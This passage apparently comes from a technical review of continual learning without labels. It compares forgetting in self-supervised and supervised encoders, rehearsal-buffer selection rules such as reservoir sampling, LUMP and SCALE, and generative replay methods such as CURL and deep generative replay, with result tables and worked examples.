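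*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* also found that labels need not cause more forgetting. One of its supervised losses, SupCon, pulls together images of the same class, much as SimCLR pulls together two views of one image. Probe accuracy on the first task dropped when training moved to the second task, as it did with SimCLR, but then slowly rose. By the end of a 200-task sequence, SupCon with no stored data outperformed ordinary supervised training that replayed five images per class.

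Marczak and colleagues also used the test of Hess and colleagues, comparing the self-supervised network with one that had skipped the first task. The network trained on CIFAR-10 and then CIFAR-100 scored 79.1% on CIFAR-10, while one trained only on CIFAR-100 scored 80.8%. When the second data set was SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the scores were 54.9% and 58.6%, and the first network had scored 88.8% before training on SVHN. By this test, the self-supervised network had kept no benefit from its first task. It still did well after CIFAR-100 because a network learns many of the same features from photographs of other objects, and badly after SVHN because it learns few of them from house numbers. The supervised network with a projector kept an advantage of 4.3 points after CIFAR-100 and 6.4 after SVHN over one that had skipped the first task.

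These results show that training without labels does not in itself protect against forgetting. They do not provide a better option for a device in the field, which has no labels to train on.

### The remaining gap to joint training

Self-supervised encoders do worse after training on tasks in sequence than after joint training. Masip and colleagues report that several studies found that this gap grew with the number of tasks. In one set of experiments, BYOL, a close relative of SimSiam, was unstable when trained sequentially without protection against forgetting, while other methods were not.

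Self-supervised learning needs more data and more passes than supervised learning, and the survey describes significant instability when each task has few images. Small tasks also hurt supervised learning. When Madaan and colleagues cut the CIFAR-100 tasks from 2,500 images to 100, average accuracy fell by about 16 points for self-supervised learning and 32 for supervised learning. Self-supervised learning may therefore remain the better of the two but still be unreliable on a device that adapts to small amounts of data.

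*Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, a study from August 2026, shows that forgetting causes only part of the performance gap between continual and joint training, although researchers often use the whole gap to measure it. Suppose that in one batch of photographs all buses are red and all lorries blue, and in the next batch the colours are swapped. Colour is enough to tell the vehicles apart within each batch, so a network that trains on one batch at a time may never learn to use their shape. Remembering both colour rules perfectly would not help it recognise a green bus. A network that trains on both batches together has to find a feature that works for all the photographs. The study calls the benefit of having the data together co-observation.

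Its first experiment used handwritten digits. A small network first learned to sort clean images into odd and even digits, then learned to sort noisy images into digits 0–4 and 5–9. The test was to sort noisy images into odd and even, which combines a skill from each task. A probe on saved copies of the network from both stages did better than a probe on the final network alone, but joint training did better still. The saved copies contained everything the network had learned in either task, so forgetting cannot explain the gap between them and joint training.

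The main experiments divided ImageNet-100 at random into four equal parts, with no change in distribution between them. They compared four ways of training:

- naive training, on one part after another;
- an ensemble, which keeps a copy of the naively trained network after each part and gives the probe the features of all the copies;
- incremental joint training, in which one network continues training on all the parts that have arrived so far;
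- offline joint training, which starts from scratch with all the data.

The ensemble cannot lose anything it has learned, so its lead over naive training measures forgetting. Incremental joint training's lead over the ensemble measures the effect of co-observation. The study attributes the remaining gap, between incremental and offline joint training, to loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn after long training.

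The table shows linear-probe accuracy after training on the last part. I-JEPA is a self-supervised method that predicts the features of an image's hidden patches from its visible ones. The replay buffers stored 1,250, 6,250 or 12,500 images from each earlier part, which the study gives as about 3%, 15% and 30%.

| Training | Labels | Barlow Twins | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 78.3 | 69.3 | 53.8 |
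| Replay, about 3% | 79.4 | 69.7 | 54.8 |
| Replay, about 15% | 80.6 | 71.6 | 56.6 |
| Replay, about 30% | 81.3 | 72.6 | 60.2 |
| Ensemble | 80.6 | 71.3 | 59.8 |
| Incremental joint | 82.8 | 73.5 | 62.6 |
| Offline joint | 83.7 | 76.4 | 69.4 |

For Barlow Twins, the 7.2-point gap consists of 2.0 points from forgetting, 2.3 from co-observation and 2.9 from plasticity. For I-JEPA, the 15.5-point gap consists of 6.0, 2.8 and 6.7 points respectively. Forgetting is therefore well under half of the gap for either method. The supervised network lost 2.3 points to forgetting, so Barlow Twins had almost no advantage over it. I-JEPA used a different type of network, so a direct comparison is unreliable, but its naive accuracy fell from 55.9% after the first part to 53.8% after the fourth, even though all the data came from one distribution.

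These results are much less favourable to self-supervision than those of Hu and colleagues, who found a gap of only one point when they split ImageNet at random. One likely reason is that their parts had about ten times as many images, and self-supervised methods need a lot of data. The two studies also used different methods and test data.

The three causes are separated by subtraction, so the share assigned to each includes the effects of any other differences between the two kinds of training being compared. The experimenters tested whether the ensemble does badly because its copies come from a network that was forgetting as it learned. Ensembles built from networks trained with protection against forgetting did little or no better. The share assigned to plasticity is less certain. In the supervised runs, incremental joint training had all four parts of the data for only the last quarter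 of its steps, so some of its deficit may come from too little training on the full data.

### Co-observation and replay

Replay puts old and new examples into the same batch, so it can restore some co-observation as well as prevent forgetting. Methods that only preserve what the network has already learned cannot restore co-observation. CaSSLe stores no images and trains the network to keep its earlier features recoverable. In the Barlow Twins runs, it reached 72.1%, slightly above the ensemble but below both the largest replay buffer and incremental joint training.

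This second benefit required a large buffer. Storing 3% of the images raised Barlow Twins' accuracy by only 0.4 points, less than CaSSLe did with no stored images. The study concludes that a buffer of about 15% matches the ensemble. That is true for Barlow Twins and the supervised network, but I-JEPA was still three points short with a buffer of that size. Only the 30% buffer exceeded the ensemble in all three cases, and for I-JEPA the difference was smaller than the uncertainty. By the last part, that buffer held 37,500 photographs. A device with room for only a small sample would get little of the benefit that is unique to replay.

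Random parts are unusual, however, because they cause relatively little forgetting. A buffer has more forgetting to prevent when the distribution changes, and the 10% buffers of Hu and colleagues were clearly worthwhile. According to the co-observation study itself, forgetting often remains the largest source of loss.

### The premise for each kind of model

Self-supervised encoders do not always forget badly. They can lose little when later data use the same features, as when one set of everyday photographs follows another, but they lose a great deal when later data do not, as with house numbers. A car that moves from one city to the next is probably closer to the first case. Small hardware may make the losses worse because it favours small networks. In the supervised CIFAR-100 runs of *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, probe accuracy on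 the first task fell by 17 points in a narrow network and by 13 in one four times as wide.

Clustering models lack this protection. An encoder's feature for curved outlines can be useful for both old and new objects, but when a prototype moves to fit new inputs, it no longer represents the old ones, and the model forgets them. This happened in the classical self-organizing map that Vaidya and colleagues tested.

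Generators also forget when they train without protection against forgetting. Features for pen strokes may remain useful from one digit to the next, but a generator also has to produce images of the earlier digits, and its loss on new data does not measure whether it still can. Generative replay relies on this ability, so the generator needs protection before it can help another network avoid forgetting.

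## Rehearsal buffers: storing past examples without labels

Rehearsal can protect encoders, generators and clustering models because it changes only the data a model trains on. How well it works depends on which examples are kept in the buffer, which holds up to $M$ of them, and many established selection methods need labels.

### One training step

A step of rehearsal goes as follows:

1. Take a batch $B$ of new examples from the stream.
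2. Draw a batch $R$ at random from the buffer.
3. Add the average losses on the two batches.
4. Move the weights a little in the direction that lowers the sum.
5. Decide whether the new examples enter the buffer, and which old ones make room for them.

The combined loss is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\ell(w;x) \;+\; \beta\,\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\ell(w;x)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the past counts. With $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary training on the stream.

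The two-weight model from the first section shows the effect. After training on example A, the weights are (1, 1), and A is in the buffer when B arrives. The loss is half the squared error, $\beta$ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. The first step moves the weights to (0, 1), which reduces the error on B but increases it on A. At the second step, the loss on the stored copy of A raises the second weight to 1.5. Training on B alone would never change that weight. Further steps bring the weights to (−1, 3), where both outputs are correct.

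There is no agreed value for $\beta$. In *An analysis of best-practice strategies for replay and rehearsal in continual learning*, Krawczyk and Gepperth compared several choices in supervised experiments. One gives the new data a weight of $1/i$ during task $i$ and the replayed data a weight of $(i-1)/i$, so the replayed data gets 80% of the weight in the fifth task. Such explicit weights helped rehearsal most on long sequences. A task-free learner cannot use the formula directly because it is not given the task number $i$.

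Another option is to add the buffer to the current task's data and draw batches from the combined set, as *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* does. With $M$ stored examples and $n$ new ones, stored examples make up $M/(M+n)$ of the average batch. For 2,000 stored examples and 20,000 new ones, that is 9%, or about 23 images in a batch of 256.

Barlow Twins computes correlations across a whole batch, and SimCLR compares each image with all the others in its batch. Programs that use these self-supervised losses usually put new and stored images into one batch and compute a single loss, rather than adding two separate sums. A SimCLR network therefore also has to tell old images from new ones.

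A stored image can also be used to limit how much the network's features change. In the label-free version of Dark Experience Replay that Madaan and colleagues tested, the second term of the loss is $\alpha\lVert f_{\text{old}}(x) - f(x)\rVert^2$, the squared distance between the stored image's features from an earlier version of the network and its features from the current one, weighted by $\alpha$.

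### Reservoir and first-in-first-out buffers

Reservoir sampling is the simplest fair way to fill a buffer. The first $M$ examples all go in. After that, the $n$-th example enters with probability $M/n$ and replaces a stored example picked at random. Once the buffer is full, every example seen so far has the same chance of being in it, $M/N$, where $N$ is the number seen.

The proof takes one line. Suppose the rule holds after $n-1$ examples, so each is in the buffer with probability $M/(n-1)$. The next arrival evicts any particular stored example with probability $(M/n)(1/M) = 1/n$. The chance of still being there is therefore

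$$\frac{M}{n-1}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{M}{n}$$

Reservoir sampling needs no labels, no task boundaries and no advance knowledge of the stream's length. Its weakness is that each task's share of the buffer shrinks as tasks accumulate. If each task has 20,000 examples, a buffer with room for 2,000 holds about 400 from each task after five tasks and about 40 from each after 50. If each task contains ten kinds of object, 40 examples leave about four pictures of each kind. *SLE-FNO* (2026), which applies replay to networks that model physical systems, points out the same consequence of a fixed memory.

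A first-in-first-out buffer always discards its oldest example. With the same 2,000 places, it would hold nothing from the first task after a tenth of the second. Cignoni, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) still chose it for single-pass self-supervised learning in *CLA*, because it gives every example the same expected number of training steps. Reservoir sampling would spread training less evenly, since fewer than 10,000 of the 100,000 examples in the five-task stream above would ever enter the buffer, and a few of the early ones would stay for a very long time. Cignoni and colleagues accept the bias towards recent data because a second loss in their method keeps the features of replayed images close to earlier ones.

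In a single-pass stream, a buffer also lets the network train on an image more than once. Purushwalkam, Morgado and Gupta (2022), in *The Challenges of Continuous Self-Supervised Learning*, measured this benefit with SimSiam on 20 million Flickr photographs. After one pass without a buffer, a linear probe on the learned features scored 32.3% on ImageNet. With a first-in-first-out buffer of 64,000 images (0.3% of the data) and ten training batches for every batch that arrived, the score was 41.8%, compared with 41.9% for ten full passes over the data. Almost none of this gain comes from remembering the distant past, so an improvement from replay in a single-pass learner is not by itself evidence that replay prevents forgetting.

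### Choosing examples without labels

With labels, a program can reserve an equal number of buffer slots for each class so that rare classes are not lost. It cannot do this without labels. *Structural-Entropy-Based Sample Selection for Efficient and Effective Learning* (2024) reports that several selection methods designed for labelled data did worse than random selection when there were no labels and only a small share of the data could be chosen.

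Masip and colleagues describe several ways to choose examples without labels. Some methods cluster the features and keep an example or two from each cluster. *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) waits until the buffer is full, then clusters everything in it and keeps one real example to represent each cluster. Other methods keep the buffer diverse by dropping whatever most resembles something already stored. A third group estimates how informative each example is. EDSR, for instance, looks for a small subset that shares as much information as possible with the whole task, while CUCL keeps the images that its learned set of typical features describes worst.

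All of these depend on the encoder's features, which keep changing. Early in training, the features may hardly reflect what is in an image, and distances computed earlier may no longer be accurate. Purushwalkam and colleagues handle this by keeping a moving average of each stored image's features and updating it whenever they train on that image.

### LUMP: blending old and new images

LUMP, the blending method of Madaan and colleagues, selects stored images uniformly at random and combines each new image with one of them, pixel by pixel:

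$$\tilde{x} = \lambda\, x_{\text{new}} + (1-\lambda)\, x_{\text{stored}}$$

The program draws a new $\lambda$ each time from a distribution between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, a pixel with brightness 200 in the new image and 100 in the old one becomes 170. The network then receives two altered views of the blend and trains with the usual SimSiam or Barlow Twins loss. Supervised versions also have to blend the labels, but there are no labels here. The blend replaces the new image, so the batch does not grow.

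The table compares LUMP with label-free Dark Experience Replay. It gives accuracy in per cent, with forgetting in points in brackets.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam, Dark Experience Replay | 91.2 (4.6) | 77.3 (9.3) | 71.9 (8.4) |
| SimSiam, LUMP | 91.0 (2.9) | 82.3 (4.7) | 76.7 (3.5) |
| Barlow Twins, Dark Experience Replay | 88.7 (2.4) | 73.5 (8.0) | 68.6 (7.9) |
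| Barlow Twins, LUMP | 90.3 (1.1) | 80.2 (3.5) | 72.2 (2.4) |

LUMP closed 63% of the gap between unprotected SimSiam and joint training on the CIFAR-100 sequence, and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet. It closed only 16% on the short CIFAR-10 sequence, where Synaptic Intelligence, which stores no images, did better. Blending also made the features learned on CIFAR-10 transfer less well to other datasets. SimSiam features learned with LUMP scored 45.2% on house numbers, compared with 49.7% without protection, and were about three points worse on the unfamiliar classes of CIFAR-100. After the CIFAR-100 sequence, LUMP's features transferred at least as well as the unprotected ones.

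These networks trained for 200 passes over the data. SCALE instead addresses devices that receive each frame only once.

### SCALE: a buffer for a single pass

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE*, assume a single-pass, task-free stream with no labels and an unknown number of classes. Their example is a camera on a self-driving car, but their experiments use small still images.

The buffer holds 1,280 images. Each step combines 128 new images with 128 stored ones and makes two altered views of each, 512 views in all. For every view $i$ of a new image, the program looks for other new views whose features are similar to its own beyond a threshold. This set, $\Gamma_i$, stands in for "images of the same class". The loss for view $i$ is

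$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|\Gamma_i|}\sum_{j\in\Gamma_i}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

where $z$ is a view's feature vector and $\tau$ a constant. The numerator rewards similarity to the views in $\Gamma_i$. The sum below the line runs over all the other views, stored ones included, and penalises similarity to them. Stored images therefore appear only as things a new image should differ from.

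To limit forgetting, a second loss compares the similarities among all 512 views under the current network with those under the network from one batch earlier, and penalises changes. A weight of 0.1 worked best in most streams. Adding this loss raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30.5% to 32.2%.

SCALE chooses which images to keep by pooling the buffer with the new batch and repeatedly splitting the group with the greatest internal differences, until there are as many groups as places in the buffer. It then keeps one image from each group. Yu and colleagues compared this rule with four others on streams in which some classes lasted longer than others. The scores are percentages from a nearest-neighbour probe.

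| Rule for filling the buffer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (20 broad classes) | Tiny-ImageNet (10 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 32.4 | 21.2 | 27.7 |
| Random | 29.8 | 20.1 | 23.7 |
| K-means clustering | 31.6 | 22.2 | 29.1 |
| Minimum redundancy | 23.7 | 19.8 | 25.1 |
| Repeated splitting (SCALE) | 32.2 | 23.2 | 31.3 |

The rule that used labels came out ahead only on CIFAR-10, by 0.2 points, so a buffer chosen without labels need not be worse. The gain over choosing examples at random ranges from two to eight points. Every score is still low, though. Guessing would give 10% on the two ten-class problems, and SCALE reaches about 32%, far below what multi-pass training achieves on similar images.

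Purushwalkam and colleagues proposed the minimum redundancy rule, which finds the two most similar images in the buffer and discards one of them. On CIFAR-10, it did worse than random choice. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the rule selecting only for dissimilarity and ignoring the overall distribution, which fills the buffer with unusual images.

### The label-free prototype buffer

*Prototype-Based Continual Learning with Label-free Replay Buffer and Cluster Preservation Loss* (Aghasanli, Li and Angelov, 2025) uses DINOv2, a large pretrained self-supervised model, to turn each image into 1,024 features. DINOv2 stays frozen, and training changes only a linear layer that maps these to 512 features.

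After each task, K-means groups the task's examples into clusters. The example nearest each cluster's centre becomes its prototype. The program then selects the five most informative feature dimensions. Along each dimension, it takes the points one, two and three standard deviations to either side of the centre and stores the real example nearest each point. This gives 30 support samples and one prototype, or 31 stored examples per class. The buffer therefore records each cluster's spread as well as its location. While the model trains on the next task, a preservation loss penalises any shift in the distribution of the stored examples' features.

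| Training | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | Caltech-256, 16 tasks | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 tasks | ImageNet at 32 pixels, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, all data at once | 84.5 | 92.0 | 82.1 | 60.3 |
| Labels on new data, none in the buffer | 83.3 | 92.9 | 84.6 | 58.7 |
| No labels in training | 77.1 | 83.5 | 74.1 | 51.9 |

As the middle row indicates, the main version of the method stores past examples without labels but still needs labels for incoming data. The unsupervised version clusters new examples instead and scores six to eleven points lower, but it still beat iCaRL, a well-known supervised rehearsal method, on CIFAR-100.

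These results are hard to carry over to a car because of two features of the design. The number of clusters equals the number of classes in each task, so someone has to supply that number and signal when the task ends. Most of the network is also frozen, so that part cannot forget. Without the preservation loss, the labelled version fell from 83.3% to 20.7% on CIFAR-100, so that loss clearly matters. However, the ablation tests vary the losses and not the choice of examples, so they do not show whether 31 random examples per class would have done as well.

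### A car in traffic

Video makes selection harder, because neighbouring frames are almost copies. Suppose a car drives through varied streets for ten minutes and then stands in a jam for fifty. At 30 frames a second, that is 18,000 street frames and 90,000 nearly identical ones. With 2,000 places, the rules would leave roughly this:

| Rule | Street frames kept | Jam frames kept |
|---|---|---|
| First-in-first-out | None | 2,000, all from the last 67 seconds |
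| Reservoir sampling | About 330 | About 1,670 |
| K-means, one frame per cluster | Most of the buffer | Few, since extra clusters in the jam gain little |
| Minimum redundancy | Nearly all of the buffer | A handful, plus any odd frames such as glare |
| Repeated splitting | Nearly all of the buffer | A few, spread over whatever variety the jam offers |

If a cyclist passes between the stationary cars for two seconds early in the jam, first-in-first-out loses all 60 frames of the cyclist. Reservoir sampling keeps one on average, and has about a one in three chance of keeping none. The diversity rules are likely to keep several, provided the encoder's features change when the cyclist appears.

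Purushwalkam and colleagues also trained SimSiam on KrishnaCam, nine months of video from a camera worn by a graduate student, and scored its features on ImageNet. Training without a buffer scored 0.4%, and a first-in-first-out buffer of 64,000 frames scored 1.7%. A minimum-redundancy buffer of the same size reached 17.9%, close to the 19.2% from training on fully shuffled frames. When the stream held only 16 frames from each video clip, the two buffers scored about the same.

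That contrast overstates the advantage of minimum redundancy, because first-in-first-out is the weakest alternative for such a stream. *Memory Storyboard* (Yang and Ren, 2025) compared minimum redundancy with reservoir sampling on KrishnaCam and on 221 hours of video from a camera on a small child's head. The scores below are for SimCLR trained on the child's video and tested on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. "Two-tier" means a large reservoir plus a small first-in-first-out buffer for recent frames.

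| Buffer | 10,000 frames | 50,000 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 33.0 | 38.0 |
| Minimum redundancy | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Two-tier | 33.8 | 39.2 |

The score was 5.8% without replay and 44.0% with all frames shuffled. Having a buffer mattered far more than how it was filled, although minimum redundancy gained up to 4.6 points on some tests with SimSiam. Reservoir sampling does well here because the video is so long. Keeping 50,000 of 18.2 million frames leaves about one every 15 seconds, and frames that far apart usually differ, though they would not in the jam.

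Thinning the stream before it reaches the buffer is an improvement that takes few resources. Yang and Ren got their best results when about three frames a second entered the short-term buffer. At that rate, a first-in-first-out buffer of 2,000 frames would cover 11 minutes of driving instead of 67 seconds.

*Learning from One Continuous Video Stream*, a 2023 paper on learning from unshuffled video, objects that Purushwalkam and colleagues tested their buffer only on unrelated image classification, not on the video itself. Yang and Ren partly address this objection by testing on labelled frames from the child's video, where SimCLR scored 19.1% without replay and 49.3% with a 10,000-frame reservoir.

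### Overfitting to the buffer

*Self-Supervised Models are Continual Learners* (2021), which introduced CaSSLe, doubts that rehearsal suits self-supervised training, because such training needs many passes over the data. In its experiments, two standard replay methods did not reduce forgetting. The paper attributes this to the lack of stored labels, which help supervised replay, and to overfitting, because the network sees the few stored images so often that it learns peculiarities the rest of the old data does not share.

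Replay can repeat stored images more often than one might expect. If the buffer holds 2,000 images, the new task has 20,000, and each batch is half old and half new, the network sees each new image once per pass and each stored image ten times. After 200 passes, it has trained on each stored image 2,000 times, and the repetition starts again with the next task.

Heavy reuse of a small pool of images hurts accuracy, but repetition alone does not. Purushwalkam and colleagues trained on a stream of one million photographs, with 200 training batches for every batch that arrived. Each image was used about 200 times whatever the size of the buffer, but with a small buffer those uses came closer together. A buffer of 16,000 images reached 30.5% accuracy on ImageNet, one of 256,000 reached 38.8%, and 200 ordinary passes over the full million reached 41.7%. At ten uses per image, on a larger stream,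 the 16,000-image buffer did as well as the others.

Several methods try to make replay less repetitive. LUMP pairs a stored image with a different new one each time, and 2,000 stored and 20,000 new images allow 40 million pairs. In the CaSSLe paper's experiments, this helped only somewhat, and LUMP beat the other baselines only with the Barlow Twins loss. SCALE uses stored images only as contrasts, explicitly to avoid overfitting. Masip and colleagues describe methods that vary the strength of the image alterations or add noise to the targets for replayed images.

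The objection is also overstated for long streams. With Yang and Ren's default settings, a frame that entered the 10,000-frame reservoir was used in training roughly 1,500 times on average, yet replay raised accuracy from 5.8% to 33.0%. Much of that gain probably comes from breaking up batches of near-identical frames.

Replay can have only a small benefit even when the model does not overfit the buffer. In *Learning Representations for New Sound Classes With Continual Self-Supervised Learning* (2022), the buffer kept every past recording, so there was no small set of examples to overfit. Replay still helped SimCLR less than it helped supervised training, because SimCLR had forgotten less without it.

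Yang and Ren's finding on how to compose a batch may be the most practical one for a device with little memory. With 50,000 or more frames in long-term memory, drawing heavily on old data continued to help as the stream went on. With 10,000 or fewer, the network began to overfit those frames, and it eventually did better when more of each batch came from recent ones. A small buffer therefore limits both how much old data the device can keep and how often training can safely reuse it.

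## Generative replay: producing past examples from a model

In generative replay, a generator produces fresh batches of examples as needed during training, so the device can delete the original data and does not have to reuse a small, fixed set of old examples. The generator's quality limits the quality of the replayed examples.

### Pseudorehearsal

Anthony Robins proposed a forerunner of generative replay, called pseudorehearsal, in 1995. Before new training starts, the program feeds made-up inputs to the trained network and records the outputs. It then mixes these pairs into the new training data, so the network keeps producing its old outputs while it learns the new task. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017) note in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* that random noise works as input for tasks as simple as pairing two binary patterns, but that none of the early methods had worked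 on large, realistic inputs.

The made-up inputs need to resemble the old data, as the two-weight model from the first section shows. After training on example A, its weights are (1, 1). Suppose the made-up input is (0, 1), for which the model outputs 1. Training on this pair together with example B leads to the weights (−1, 1), which fit both the made-up pair and B, but the output for A is now 0, the same as without replay. If the made-up input had been (1, 1), training would have reached (−1, 3), which is right for both A and B. Adding more random inputs would not help, because they would pull both weights back towards 1 and stop the model from learning B.

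### Deep generative replay

Shin and colleagues therefore replaced the random inputs with the output of a trained generator. Their system pairs the generator with a second network, the solver, which does the actual task. Each new task goes as follows:

1. Freeze a copy of the generator and the solver as they stood after the previous task.
2. Draw artificial examples from the frozen generator.
3. Run these examples through the frozen solver and use its outputs as their labels.
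4. Mix them with real examples of the new task.
5. Train the next generator to produce data like the whole mixture.
6. Train the next solver on the same mixture.
7. Delete the frozen copies and the real data.

The solver's loss is

$$L = r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{new}}\big[\ell(S(x),y)\big] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G_{\text{old}}}\big[\ell(S(x'),S_{\text{old}}(x'))\big]$$

where $S$ is the solver, $G_{\text{old}}$ the frozen generator and $r$ the weight of the new task. An unsupervised encoder has no use for step 3. It trains with the same loss as in ordinary rehearsal, except that the old batch comes from the generator.

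If half of the mixture is always new data, the first task's share of what the generator learns halves with every later task, reaching 1/16 after five tasks. Setting $r$ to $1/i$ for the $i$-th task, as in Krawczyk and Gepperth's rehearsal experiments, keeps all the shares equal.

Shin and colleagues tested the method with labels. They split MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each. A classifier without replay forgot the earlier digits completely, and replaying random noise did not help. Generative replay worked almost as well as replaying real images. In another test, the first generator and classifier learned from real digits, and each of four later pairs learned from scratch using only the previous pair's output. Accuracy on real digits fell only from 98.81% to 98.56%. The method did less well when the classes were digits in photographs of house numbers,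 and Shin and colleagues acknowledge that it depends heavily on the generator's quality.

Generated examples, like stored ones, can also let a model see some data from different tasks together. In *Continual Learning*, a thesis on replay, Lesort (2020) argues that this gives replay a clear advantage over methods that only restrict changes to the weights, under which a model may never learn to tell apart classes from different tasks.

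### Three kinds of generator

A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt image and pushes the codes towards a bell-curve distribution. After training, the decoder can turn a random code drawn from that distribution into a new image.

Shin and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. One turns random numbers into images, and the other learns to distinguish these images from real ones.

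A diffusion model learns to remove noise. The program takes a real image $x_0$ and adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to it, and the network $\varepsilon_\theta$ learns to predict that noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon \qquad\quad \ell = \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps.

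### CURL: replay without labels or task boundaries

*Continual Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Rao, Visin and colleagues, 2019) applied generative replay to unlabelled, task-free streams. Its method, CURL, is a variational autoencoder whose codes come from several bell curves, or components, instead of one, and each component serves as a cluster. To produce an old example, the program picks a component, favouring those the model has used most, draws a code from it and decodes the code. Training alternates between batches of real images and batches generated by a frozen snapshot of the model.

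CURL puts images that it represents poorly into a small buffer. When the buffer is full, CURL adds a component by copying the existing one that fits these images best and training the copy on them. Each new component adds about 10,000 weights to the roughly 2.5 million that all components share.

A task-free learner also has to decide when to replace the snapshot. Rao and colleagues compared several rules on a stream that showed the ten MNIST digits one after another, for 10,000 training steps each.

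| When CURL takes a new snapshot | Clusters at the end | Clustering accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At each change of digit | 25 | 77.7 |
| Ten times as often | 38 | 49.1 |
| Before adding a component | 35 | 57.8 |
| Never (no replay) | 56 | 45.4 |

The best version used fewer than half as many clusters as the version without replay, so extra clusters do not explain its advantage. Taking snapshots ten times as often removed nearly all of this advantage. By the end of the stream, the model's knowledge of the first digit has passed through nine snapshots if one is taken per digit, or about 90 if ten are. Rao and colleagues explain that with frequent snapshots, the generated data drift along with the model.

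The best rule times snapshots to the length of each digit's turn, so it requires knowing that length. Taking a snapshot before adding a component doesn't require this information, but on MNIST it recovered only 30% of the difference, although the paper describes it as largely recovering the lost performance. When the digits changed gradually, it reached 64.9%, compared with 79.4% for the best rule.

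Results on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, were less favourable. Clustering accuracy was about 13% with or without replay, although replay nearly halved the number of clusters.

### Stored codes with a decoder for each task

Vaidya and colleagues cite Ayub and Wagner's *EEC* (2021) as an example of a resource-intensive generative method. For each task, EEC trains an autoencoder to compress images into codes and reconstruct them, and it stores the codes and the decoder on the device. EEC can also replace a group of similar codes with their average, called a centroid, and a covariance matrix that records how the codes vary around it.

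The method can then recreate old images in two ways. Decoding a stored code reconstructs a particular image, while decoding a random code drawn from around a centroid produces a new image of the same general kind, called a pseudo-image. The method's forerunner, *Storing Encoded Episodes as Concepts for Continual Learning* (2020), keeps a pseudo-image only if its predicted label matches the centroid's label, and keeps as many pseudo-images as there were codes in the group. Reconstructions and pseudo-images can both differ considerably from the originals, so the loss gives them less weight than real images of the new task.

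EEC keeps a separate decoder for every earlier task. It therefore always reconstructs an image from the first task in a single decoding step, using a code made from real data, and later tasks do not degrade the image.

The method is only partly unsupervised. The autoencoders need no labels, but the stored codes and centroids are labeled, and the network it protects from forgetting is a classifier. The same approach could protect an unsupervised learner, but it could not check the pseudo-images' labels.

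Stored codes can also help when neither stored images nor a generator works well enough. *Continual Learning for Real-World Autonomous Systems* (Shaheen, Hanif and colleagues, 2021) describes Maximally Interfered Retrieval, which chooses the old examples that new training is most likely to disturb. The method's developers considered both kinds of replay unfeasible on CIFAR-10, so they compressed incoming images with a pretrained autoencoder.

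### *Replay to Remember* and its pretrained models

Mandalika, Vardhan and Nambiar (2025) describe the unsupervised method in *Replay to Remember (R2R)* as working without any prior training. A small autoencoder starts from random weights and turns unlabelled images into codes, which the program groups into clusters. The program marks an image as uncertain if the distance from its code to the cluster's centre exceeds the cluster's average by more than one standard deviation.

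The program then names each uncertain cluster using ten of its images. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, generates candidate names, and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, selects the one that best fits the images. Stable Diffusion v1.4, an image generator, uses that name as a prompt to produce labelled pictures for further training.

All three models are pretrained. Mandalika and colleagues argue that CLIP and DeepSeek-R1 only guide the prompts, but Stable Diffusion produces every replayed image. If the autoencoder trains on Stable Diffusion's pictures of frogs, part of what it learns about frogs comes from Stable Diffusion's training data. The candidate names also resemble the class names of well-known test collections, which gives the method a hint about the classes it will find. The claim of no prior training therefore holds only for the autoencoder's starting weights.

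The paper's only comparison of starting with and without pretrained weights does not support the claim either, because it reports uncertainty thresholds instead of accuracy.

Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 98.1% with generated images and 33.8% without them. Removing the generated images also removes their labels and the outside knowledge they provide, so the difference does not measure how much forgetting the method prevented. A classifier trained only on Stable Diffusion's images would have been a useful control. The averages also cover all five stages of training, so they can be high even when accuracy declines sharply. On Tiny-ImageNet the average was 59.7%, but accuracy fell from 83.4% after the first task to 27.7% after the fifth.

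Stable Diffusion does not train on the stream, so it cannot forget anything, but it also cannot learn from the stream. For example, it will produce generic pictures of buses rather than pictures that match the buses in a particular city.

### Errors that build up from task to task

A generator trained on the stream has to learn old tasks from its predecessor's output. The first generator trains on real images of task 1. The second learns task 1 from images the first generated, and the third learns it from images the second generated. After $T$ tasks, the examples of task 1 have been through $T-1$ rounds of regeneration.

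Small losses compound over successive rounds. If each round kept 95% of the variety in the old examples, ten rounds would leave $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, and 50 rounds would leave 8%. At 99% per round, 50 rounds would leave 61%. These rates are assumptions, and real losses may vary from round to round, but the oldest tasks are likely to lose the most variety because they have been through the most rounds.

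Even a perfect generator would lose rare examples by chance. Suppose one old image in 1,000 shows a tram, and the program generates 1,000 images for the next round. The chance that none of them shows a tram is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. In that case, neither the next generator nor any later one would have trams to learn from. A buffer can also lose its only picture of a tram, but the picture does not deteriorate while it is stored.

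### Repeated training on generated flowers

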